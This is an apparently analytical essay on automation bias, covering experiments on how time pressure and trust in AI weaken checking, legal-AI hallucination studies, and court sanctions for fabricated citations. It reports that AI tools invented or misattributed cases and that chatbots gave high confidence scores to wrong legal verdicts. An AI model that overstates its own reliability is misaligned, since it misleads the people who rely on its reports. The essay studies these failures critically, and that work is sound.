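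People also changed their answers more often after the short look, on 17.7% of trials compared with 14.8%. The paper's title describes this as increased reliance, but Hua and colleagues point out that people whose first answers are worse will disagree with an accurate system more often, and so have more chances to switch. The results support this explanation. After the short look, people gave about 15% more wrong first answers and changed their answers about 20% more often, so the extra wrong answers could account for most of the extra switching without any greater willingness to follow the system.

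Early work by Rice and colleagues reported that time pressure could be helpful. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in a simulated drone task, and those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the automated aid. A later paper, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, summarises a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller with a highly reliable aid. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid's advice and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure followed the advice and did at least as well as the aid. The later paper found that this advantage was greater when targets were hard to find.

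The argument has two limits. First, it holds only if the tool is more accurate than the hurried person, and in Rieger and colleagues' mouse-search study it was not. People were right about 88% of the time without the aid and 86% with it, because the aid itself was right only 85% of the time. Second, the best weight to give the tool's advice is best only on average. A person who follows a good tool more closely will do better across a hundred cases but worse in the few where the tool is wrong, and in some kinds of work those few cases cause most of the harm.

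### Pressure from money and responsibility

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested the effects of both deadlines and financial penalties. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do barely better than chance. Each worker gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong half of the time. Correct answers earned a 50-cent bonus. In one condition, wrong answers also cost workers 80 cents, and in another, workers earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

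The risk of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. The time limit did more damage, even though it was not tight. Workers took about 30 seconds per review without a limit and about 20 with one, so they hurried much more than they needed to. One wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

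Haduong and Smith conclude that workers in a hurry relied more on the AI, but their measurements only partly support this. Among workers who saw an explanation with each verdict, the time limit made them worse at resisting wrong advice, as heavier reliance would. But they also corrected fewer of their own mistakes by following good advice, and heavier reliance should have led them to correct more. It seems more likely that hurrying made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

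Time pressure may also make people feel slightly less responsible for their decisions. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their own responsibility at 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. Advice from an AI had a somewhat larger effect, lowering the rating from 75.2 to 69.1. Both effects were small, and Salatino and colleagues found no sign that the time limit or the advice changed how often participants chose to attack.

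### Why the results disagree

The most important question for unchecked output is whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice. Tatasciore and Loft examined this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, an experiment in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a tool's advice. Salatino and colleagues report that participants caught fewer of the tool's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

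| Experiment | Time allowed | When the advice appeared | Wrong advice under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds or no limit | With the image | Succeeded equally often |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60-second target or no limit | With the puzzle | Followed more often (59%, up from 41%) |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60-second target or no limit | After a first answer | Smaller increase (44%, up from 36%) |
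| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds' viewing | After a first answer | No detectable increase |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 seconds | With the task | Caught less often |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds or no limit | After a first answer | Resisted less well when the AI gave explanations |

The number of errors in the advice explains part of the disagreement. Swaroop and colleagues' AI gave flawed recommendations 40% of the time, and Haduong and Smith's was wrong half the time, so both experiments produced many cases of people handling bad advice. Hua and colleagues wanted a realistically accurate system, so each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time. Those verdicts reduced accuracy by 44% after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. We would expect this pattern if time pressure did harm, but there were too few cases to be sure. Experiments with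 more accurate tools have to be larger to show how people handle the tools' mistakes.

Testing the same people with and without a timer can also hide an effect. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked with a timer kept up their faster pace after it was removed, so the blocks without timers were not a fair comparison. The larger effect appeared only in their second experiment, in which each person worked under one condition throughout.

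Rieger and colleagues offer two further reasons why they found no extra dependence on the aid, whereas Rice and colleagues did. The earlier experiments set much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to follow the aid. The luggage task was also easy enough for people to do well without help.

Researchers also use "reliance" to mean different things. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey's 2020 experiments as evidence that people rely on automation less under time pressure, while Salatino and colleagues cite the same experiments to support the view that pressure may cause over-reliance. Agreeing with a tool, moving towards its estimate and failing to notice its mistakes are separate outcomes, and pressure can change one without changing the others.

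### From a ten-second countdown to a filing due at midnight

No participant in these experiments had to check a long generated document against outside sources. Participants judged one item at a time, and the evidence they needed was on the screen or had just left it. A lawyer with a brief due at midnight may have several hours, can decide what to check first and can sometimes ask for an extension. Rosbach and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own countdown, since pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a clock on each one. The participants also had little to lose. A wrong answer in Haduong and Smith's experiment cost at most $1.30, counting the missed bonus, and no client, patient or judge was waiting for the answer in any of the experiments.

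The argument for relying on the tool when time is short is also much weaker for a legal citation. In the experiments, people who didn't take the advice had to rely on their own hurried judgement, which got worse as time ran out. A lawyer can instead check a citation in a legal database, which is just as accurate under a deadline. There may be no time for the search, but that is no reason to believe the case exists. Judging whether the brief's argument is persuasive is closer to what the pathologists did, and a tired lawyer might reasonably give more weight to a good tool for that task.

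People who ask an AI to write a whole brief often have no first estimate of their own, so their weight of advice can't be calculated. The closest laboratory equivalent is showing people advice before they have formed a view, the condition in which Swaroop and colleagues found the sharpest rise in over-reliance. A full draft might anchor people more strongly than a one-word recommendation, but these experiments did not test that.

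Reduced searching is the effect most likely to carry over to other settings. Both studies that measured it found it, and it does not depend on people trusting the tool more than before. Haduong and Smith's workers left a third of their time unused, which suggests that a deadline can shorten a check even when there is enough time to do it properly. Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment suggests that the habit can outlast the deadline. Their participants kept it for only a few minutes in a puzzle game, but office workers who face tight deadlines every week would have much longer to acquire it.

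## How confidence in a tool weakens checking

People may spend less time checking a tool's output once it has a good record, even when they are not in a hurry. Suppose a lawyer looks up every citation in ten AI-written drafts and finds nothing wrong. The lookups took hours and changed nothing, so checking an eleventh draft seems like a waste. The record is also evidence that the tool is accurate. Someone who starts out treating every error rate as equally likely should put the chance that the next draft is wrong at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* correct drafts in a row. That is 50% before the first draft, 8% after ten and 2% after fifty.

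Once the lawyer stops checking, they will learn of an error only if someone else finds it. The drafts will therefore keep seeming correct even if the tool gets worse, and the lawyer's confidence can keep growing without any new evidence.

### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting what a breast image shows. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

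| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists overruled about one correct suggestion in five, so they were not copying blindly, but they chose poorly which suggestions to overrule. The results imply that they rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly and that the very experienced group rated about 71% correctly. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%.

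The results are consistent with the idea that a tool's good start makes people less careful, but they don't prove it. The experiment had no comparison group that saw wrong suggestions from the start, and such a group might have followed them just as often.

The suggestions were also simulated, and a real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. The 30% error rate was high and came without warning. A tool with that error rate would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so radiologists who took the opening run as a sign of a better tool were reasoning sensibly from a misleading sample. A more accurate tool would mislead them less often, but the low-prevalence effect suggests they might miss a larger share of its errors.

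Dratsch and colleagues also acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, that they did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The radiologists got about a fifth of the images wrong even when the AI's suggestion was correct, and would probably have got more wrong on their own. The drop from 80% to 20% in the table therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

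An eye-tracking study gives more direct evidence that people look less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time. These omission errors resemble the shortened searches in the luggage-screening experiments.

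### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on intuition or deliberate thought. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands one step to a tool, such as a calculator, while still thinking about the problem.

Their three experiments used puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

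In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates their deference to the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the one that many people reach by themselves, and some participants would have given it anyway.

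Accuracy is a better guide to the harm. Unlike the mammography experiment, this one included a group working without AI, which solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 points when it was wrong. The harm was concentrated among people who opened the chat. If they would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, consulting a wrong chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 27 points.

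People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, with odds about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase on the trust scale. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so catching the chatbot's errors may have lowered their trust and produced part of the link. The errors also came at random from the start, so these experiments, too, don't show what effect a long run of correct output has.

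In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as participants with no time limit (72% versus 75%), so this kind of deference does not depend on a deadline.

### What happens after people meet an error

If a clean record weakens checking, finding an error should strengthen it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they checked AI-generated citations against a legal database. The 160 students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for the 80 who had never come across one.

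John and colleagues think that encountering fabricated citations may teach students to check, though they do not claim to have shown this. It is at least as plausible that students who check often find more fabrications, because people find them by looking citations up. Some of the 80 may have received invented cases without noticing. The students also reported on their own habits, and the researchers recruited them by convenience, so the averages may not represent Indian law students generally.

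About 82% of the students knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, yet 53% said they only sometimes verified AI output.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives firmer evidence because they assigned people to conditions at random. About half of the 450 participants learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the others. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The feedback and the money came together, so their effects can't be separated, and even the participants who received both accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

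### Experience and self-confidence

Experience helped in the mammography experiment. But according to Inside Precision Medicine, even the most experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years in practice, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that extensive experience protected readers completely from the AI's false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels, in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 ratings in both conditions. Thirty ratings per group is very little data, but the pattern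 makes sense because an expert quickly forms a view of the scan and can compare a wrong suggestion against it.

Reviews of medical AI report similar findings. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do, and that people defer more when the output is harder to verify. Knowing about AI may protect people less than specialist expertise does. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, mentions a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy.

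Expertise also protects less when finding an error requires checking another document. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, dealt with briefs by Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record. Howe had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool on the legal research service Westlaw, and then spent six hours working on the draft of the main brief. The briefs still contained three invented quotations and misdescribed two real cases. Long experience might help a lawyer notice a weak argument, but the lawyer still has to open an opinion to find out whether it contains a particular sentence.

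Reviewers should check a tool's output more when they are confident in their own ability, and less when they are confident in the tool. The evidence is better for the effect of confidence in the tool. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who used the chatbot at most once scored 3.45 on the trust scale, while those who used it more scored 4.44. Shaw and Nave suggest that people's belief in their own reasoning matters too, but they did not measure it. They did measure ability, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment but not in the second.

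Experts who are confident in their own judgment may dismiss good advice. The most experienced radiologists overruled nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions.

The two kinds of confidence are also hard to separate once someone has used the tool. In the first puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their own answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were in each answer, and their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been set to be right or wrong. A reviewer who decides whether to check based on how sure they feel may therefore be relying on confidence that came from the tool.

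### Tools sold as hallucination-free

Users can also become confident in a tool before they see any output. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's article on a legal technology site, collects some of the sellers' claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, now part of Thomson Reuters, wrote that CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

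These products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools did better than GPT-4 without a database, but they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately.

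"Hallucination" meant different things in the advertising and in the test. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it returned a real case decided by a different judge. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a genuine document, so LexisNexis could defend the citation as "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can find them only by reading the source, and will skip that step if they take the slogan to mean it is unnecessary.

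Magesh and colleagues finished the test in April 2024, before LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters replaced those tools, and LLRX advises caution in applying the results in 2026. Both companies disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal testing had found a lower rate. Some of the questions were deliberately awkward, including 22 that rested on a false premise, so ordinary research might produce fewer errors.

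Magesh and colleagues did not measure whether the advertising made lawyers check less. *Farris* doesn't settle that either, because Howe told the court he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, not that he had believed its marketing. But the judges cited Magesh and colleagues when they warned that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers".

A tool's statements about its own reliability can be as unreliable as its seller's. John and colleagues gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a confidence score out of 10 with each verdict. Meta AI got 19 wrong and gave a score of 9 or 10 every time. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven wrong and gave four of those verdicts a 9 or 10. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior jurist, which may have made them sound more certain.

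### When trust is earned

Trusting an accurate tool is reasonable. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. In their first experiment, people using a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. If they had kept using it the same way, it would have had to be wrong about 64% of the time before they did better without it. The advantage disappeared in the third experiment, when people had feedback and a reason to try, and solved 63% with the chatbot and 64% without it.

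Sánchez describes a stronger example from medicine, the Swedish MASAI trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. With AI, radiologists had 44% less reading work and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The researchers also counted cancers found between screenings, many of which a careless reading could have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

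The radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial and those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues may have felt equally confident in their AI, but they had very different grounds for it. In Sweden, researchers tested the tool on the work it was going to do and looked for cases it missed. Ten correct suggestions are a much weaker basis for confidence. A tool's presence in a hospital is no basis at all. Sánchez also reports that a sepsis-warning model already in clinical use scored only 0.63 in an outside evaluation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

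How much someone relies on a tool does not show whether they rely on it too much. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of work steps that 40 programmers saved by using AI. Those who saved more generally understood their finished code less well. But one group relied on AI moderately or heavily and still understood the code, apparently because they used the tool to learn about unfamiliar tasks. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that the right level of reliance depends on what the user wants to achieve. A programmer who must maintain the code needs to understand it, while one building a throwaway demonstration may not.

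A more useful test is whether a person's trust would fall if the tool got worse. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people without feedback followed right answers only about 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 35 points for people with feedback. Feedback is rare in an office, so reviewers have to create it by continuing to check some of the work. Suppose a tool's error rate rises to 5% and a reviewer fully checks one draft in ten, chosen at random. If a full check always finds the error, the reviewer will find the first one after about 200 drafts on average, by which time nine other bad drafts will have gone out. If the reviewer checked half of the drafts instead, they would find the first error after about 40, with one bad draft released.

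## Court filings: short deadlines and delegated drafts

An error in a released draft usually comes to light only if somebody later reads it closely. Court filings are read closely more often than most documents, because opponents have a reason to look for mistakes and judges explain in writing what they found. Law therefore has one of the fullest public records of unchecked AI output.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the main database of these cases. He started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often hallucinations reached the courts. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) breaks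 down the 2,203 matters in the database as of October 2026. More than half (1,264) dated from 2026, and in 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 more in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools explain most of the decline. He may be right, but the recent figures are incomplete. The cases from 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The total at the end of December 2025 was only 712, so Charlotin must have found about 230 of those older cases later. If the third-quarter figure grows by the same proportion, it will reach about 500, more than the current 462 for the first quarter. The fourth-quarter figure looks low even allowing for such a delay, though its most recent weeks are also the least complete.

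Courts also often rule months after the filings. A Mississippi judge ruled in June 2026 on briefs from late 2025, so part of the 2026 count reflects the models and habits of 2025.

### Filings that nobody catches

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, but it also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. A faulty filing therefore enters the database only if someone notices the error, a court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision.

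Charlotin's count could rise even if lawyers became no more careless. The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 10,000 filings contain an invented case, someone notices 30% of them, courts discuss half of those in decisions, and Charlotin finds 80% of the decisions. The count would be 1,200. If judges and opponents became more suspicious and noticed 60%, it would double to 2,400.

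Charlotin's database is much less likely to include some errors than others. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British tracker that had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 2026. A lawyer who corrects a brief before the judge reads it, or whose client settles, may never appear in either. Omissions will rarely appear because, if an AI-written brief leaves out a precedent that would have helped the client, there is no fake citation to report and the opponent has little to gain from pointing out the gap.

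Turning the count into a rate would also require knowing how many filings people write with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* tries to estimate this for complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate by comparing complaints with filings from Charlotin's database and with filings from before ChatGPT, so it measures resemblance to filings that had been caught. A complaint can resemble those without containing an error.

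Charlotin himself thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that the problem was "metastasizing". The count gives only a minimum, so it cannot settle the disagreement. The cases are more useful as examples of courts looking into how a check had failed.

### Which lawyers appear in the record

Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. These people often cannot afford a lawyer and may have nobody to review a draft.

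Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 to see which lawyers were getting caught. At the time, the database held another 160 US cases involving people without a lawyer. The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices and another 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were solo or small. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%.

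The 90% figure does not establish that small firms check less. They might, since they have fewer people to do it, and Pfefferkorn suggests that AI must look like a godsend to an overworked lawyer in a small office. But she also describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", so small firms would account for many of the cases even if every firm were equally careless. Their errors may also be caught more often, because a large firm facing a solo practitioner can pay someone to look up every citation, while the solo practitioner may not be able to do the same. Working out how much of the 90% reflects worse checking would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files and how closely opponents read them.

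Courts identified the AI tool in only 34 of the 114 cases. Of those 34, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools, so specialist legal products also contributed to faulty filings.

### What lawyers told the courts

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from cases in Charlotin's database in which lawyers formally explained or apologised for their errors. The journalists found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants.

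| State | What the lawyer blamed | What happened to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | A three-day deadline and a busy schedule | A paralegal wrote it, and the lawyer did not review it carefully |
| Michigan | An internet outage shortly before a midnight deadline | The lawyers' usual verification missed wrong text that AI had added |
| Florida | Unpaid work in an unfamiliar area of law | A hired paralegal wrote it, and the lawyer read it without checking the authorities |
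| Arizona | Trust in an experienced brief writer | The firm relied on the writer's "prior performance" |
| New York | The recent death of a spouse | A clerk wrote it, and the lawyer reviewed it without checking the citations |
| Texas | Email trouble and an absent assistant | A law clerk wrote it, and the lawyer read it without examining the cases closely |

Five of these six drafts came from somebody other than the lawyer responsible for the filing. In Florida, New York and Texas, the lawyer read the draft but did not check the cases it cited, much as LoDuca read the *Mata* brief for its flow.

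A lawyer who delegates a brief may miss its errors and, unlike one who asks a chatbot for it, may not know that AI wrote it. The Texas lawyer, who did not use AI and still used a dictation machine, did not know that the clerk had used AI. A warning that chatbots invent cases is little help to a reviewer who thinks a person wrote the draft.

Other lawyers knew they were using AI and trusted it. One in Washington, DC, had never had a problem with an AI product from Lexis and did not double-check its citations, despite a warning from the company. A lawyer in Louisiana said she had "mistakenly verified" her citations with Westlaw Precision, which she later learned was itself AI-assisted.

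### How far to believe the excuses

A lawyer's admission that they filed a brief without opening the cited cases is credible, because the lawyer gains little by making it and the fake citations support it. A court can also confirm a three-day deadline from its own records. It is much harder to establish that the lawyer did not check because of the deadline.

Lawyers write these explanations while facing a penalty. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), courts may consider whether misconduct was wilful or negligent. It is therefore safer for a lawyer to plead haste, illness or ignorance than to admit knowingly taking the risk. Lawyers also have some reason to tell the truth, because courts treat candid lawyers more leniently, but a judge can catch a lie about what happened more easily than a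 flattering account of why it happened.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, held in 2026 that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risks of filing unverified AI drafts. If lawyers blame deadlines more often after that ruling, it may only be because they need a different excuse.

Deadlines are also so common in litigation that facing one is weak evidence that it led a lawyer to file fake citations. Suppose lawyers file 80% of all briefs in the last two days before the deadline. If 80% of the briefs with fake citations were also filed in those two days, the deadline would have made no difference, yet four out of five of the lawyers caught could truthfully say they had been close to one. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare them with lawyers under the same pressure whose citations were sound. Neither Charlotin's database nor 404 Media's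 collection includes that group.

The time pressure may come from a mistake about the deadline. In the Texas case, the law clerk wrongly believed that the response was due that day. The clerk was also filing for the first time, so inexperience may have mattered as much as the imagined deadline.

The experiments on time pressure make haste a believable cause of unverified filings, and lawyers' excuses add only a little to that evidence. The excuses are better evidence about delegation, because a court can usually establish who wrote a brief and who signed it without judging anyone's motives.

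### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

A large firm with written rules, training and a separate citation review can make the same mistake. On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. The liquidators sought relief under Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law that deals with foreign insolvencies. Wilbur (2026) recounts in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that the motion contained invented citations and misquoted authorities.

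The firm had rules meant to prevent this. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had done so, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. The firm's office manual told them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and to check AI output independently before sending it outside the firm. The firm also had a process for reviewing legal citations, whether or not AI had produced them.

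Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring practice, told the court in a letter on April 18 that the firm had not followed its AI policies in preparing the motion. The citation review then missed the errors. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found them, and Dietderich learned of the problem a week after the filing. He called Boies Schiller to thank them and apologise.

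Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) reports roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The errors included wrong page references and volume numbers, and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. Some were AI fabrications, but Dietderich attributed others wholly or partly to manual error.

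The reviewers missed some manual errors as well as some AI errors, so too much trust in the AI may not fully explain what went wrong. Reviewers who deferred only to AI should still have caught ordinary human mistakes. The review may have been weak, perhaps because nobody opened the cases or because each person assumed that someone else had. Skitka's student pairs did no better than students working alone, so adding a reviewer does not guarantee a better check.

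Above the Law suggests that as AI does more of the drafting, people come to the document later and read it less strictly without realising. That is possible, but it is a guess, and the site acknowledges that it does not know how much of the firm's process AI had taken over.

In the passages that Above the Law quotes, Dietderich blamed neglected procedures and did not mention urgency, though an emergency motion is also an obvious setting for time pressure. If haste did contribute, it saved the clients no time, since Above the Law estimates that the errors delayed the liquidators, who were trying to trace assets, by a couple of weeks.

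People who know the risk sometimes still fail to check properly, even after someone has pointed out an error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and learned that quotations in one of his filings did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases in place, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. He fixed the reported error but, it seems, did not go back to the cases to see whether his argument still held.

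### Local counsel as a second check

US federal courts often let a lawyer from another state handle a single case if a locally licensed lawyer joins them. This *local counsel* is supposed to know the court's rules and share responsibility for the visiting lawyer's filings, so those filings should get a second reader.

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled on a brief from the previous year that contained AI-generated authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the court itself discovered them. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The local counsel, who was not fined, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

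Late delivery of a draft explains a missed check better than an ordinary deadline does, because local counsel cannot start reading until the draft arrives. But it explains the missed check only partly, since even a late draft may leave time to look up the cases by name.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, local counsel on both sides failed to check the citations, and none of the explanations that Judge Sharion Aycock recounted involved a deadline. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the Mississippi city over legal fees. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the filings, which also carried a Mississippi lawyer's signature. In late 2025, the court could not find six of the cases cited in the briefs, four cited by the city's lawyers and two by Withers's.

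Withers's lead lawyer, a solo practitioner with no AI policy, used a drafting program called First Drafts and did not verify its output. Local counsel worked at a firm with an AI policy but did not know that her colleague was using AI. The two discussed the substance of each draft before filing, but neither checked the citations, so local counsel's review could not have exposed an invented case.

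The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the output of its research software, and she had attended several courses that covered AI. She still relied on the software without checking its output, although the firm had been using it for only about 90 days and, by her own initial account, it was not designed to cover Mississippi. Her local counsel did not see the filings before they were submitted. He had let her add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read, and she continued to do so with these.

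The city's lead lawyer pointed out that her legal arguments were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama court's warning that leniency on this ground would encourage lawyers "who are already confident in their legal conclusion" to rely on unverified AI. Such confidence could plausibly lead to skipped checks, since a lawyer who already knows the rule may treat the citation as a formality and not read the case.

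The opposing side caught the errors at Sullivan & Cromwell, but not here. Withers's brief opposing summary judgment responded to a city memorandum that cited an invented case, yet the court had to find the problem itself. Lawyers have a financial reason to look for invented cases, since courts increasingly make the side that cited them pay for the time spent exposing them. Bloomberg Law reports that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents $59,500. But an opponent who also relies on AI, or who reads only the argument, may not look up the cases.

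The court could not rely on the tainted briefs to decide the motion for summary judgment, and it cancelled the trial set for March 2026. It fined all four lawyers and removed them from the case, so both clients had to find new lawyers.

Withers's lead lawyer told the court that she had not known in 2025 that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. The lawyer certainly knew by the hearing in January 2026, where she apologised. In March she filed two documents containing invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, again without verifying them. Ignorance cannot explain those filings, and being caught once may not be enough to change how someone works.

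### Court orders released before review

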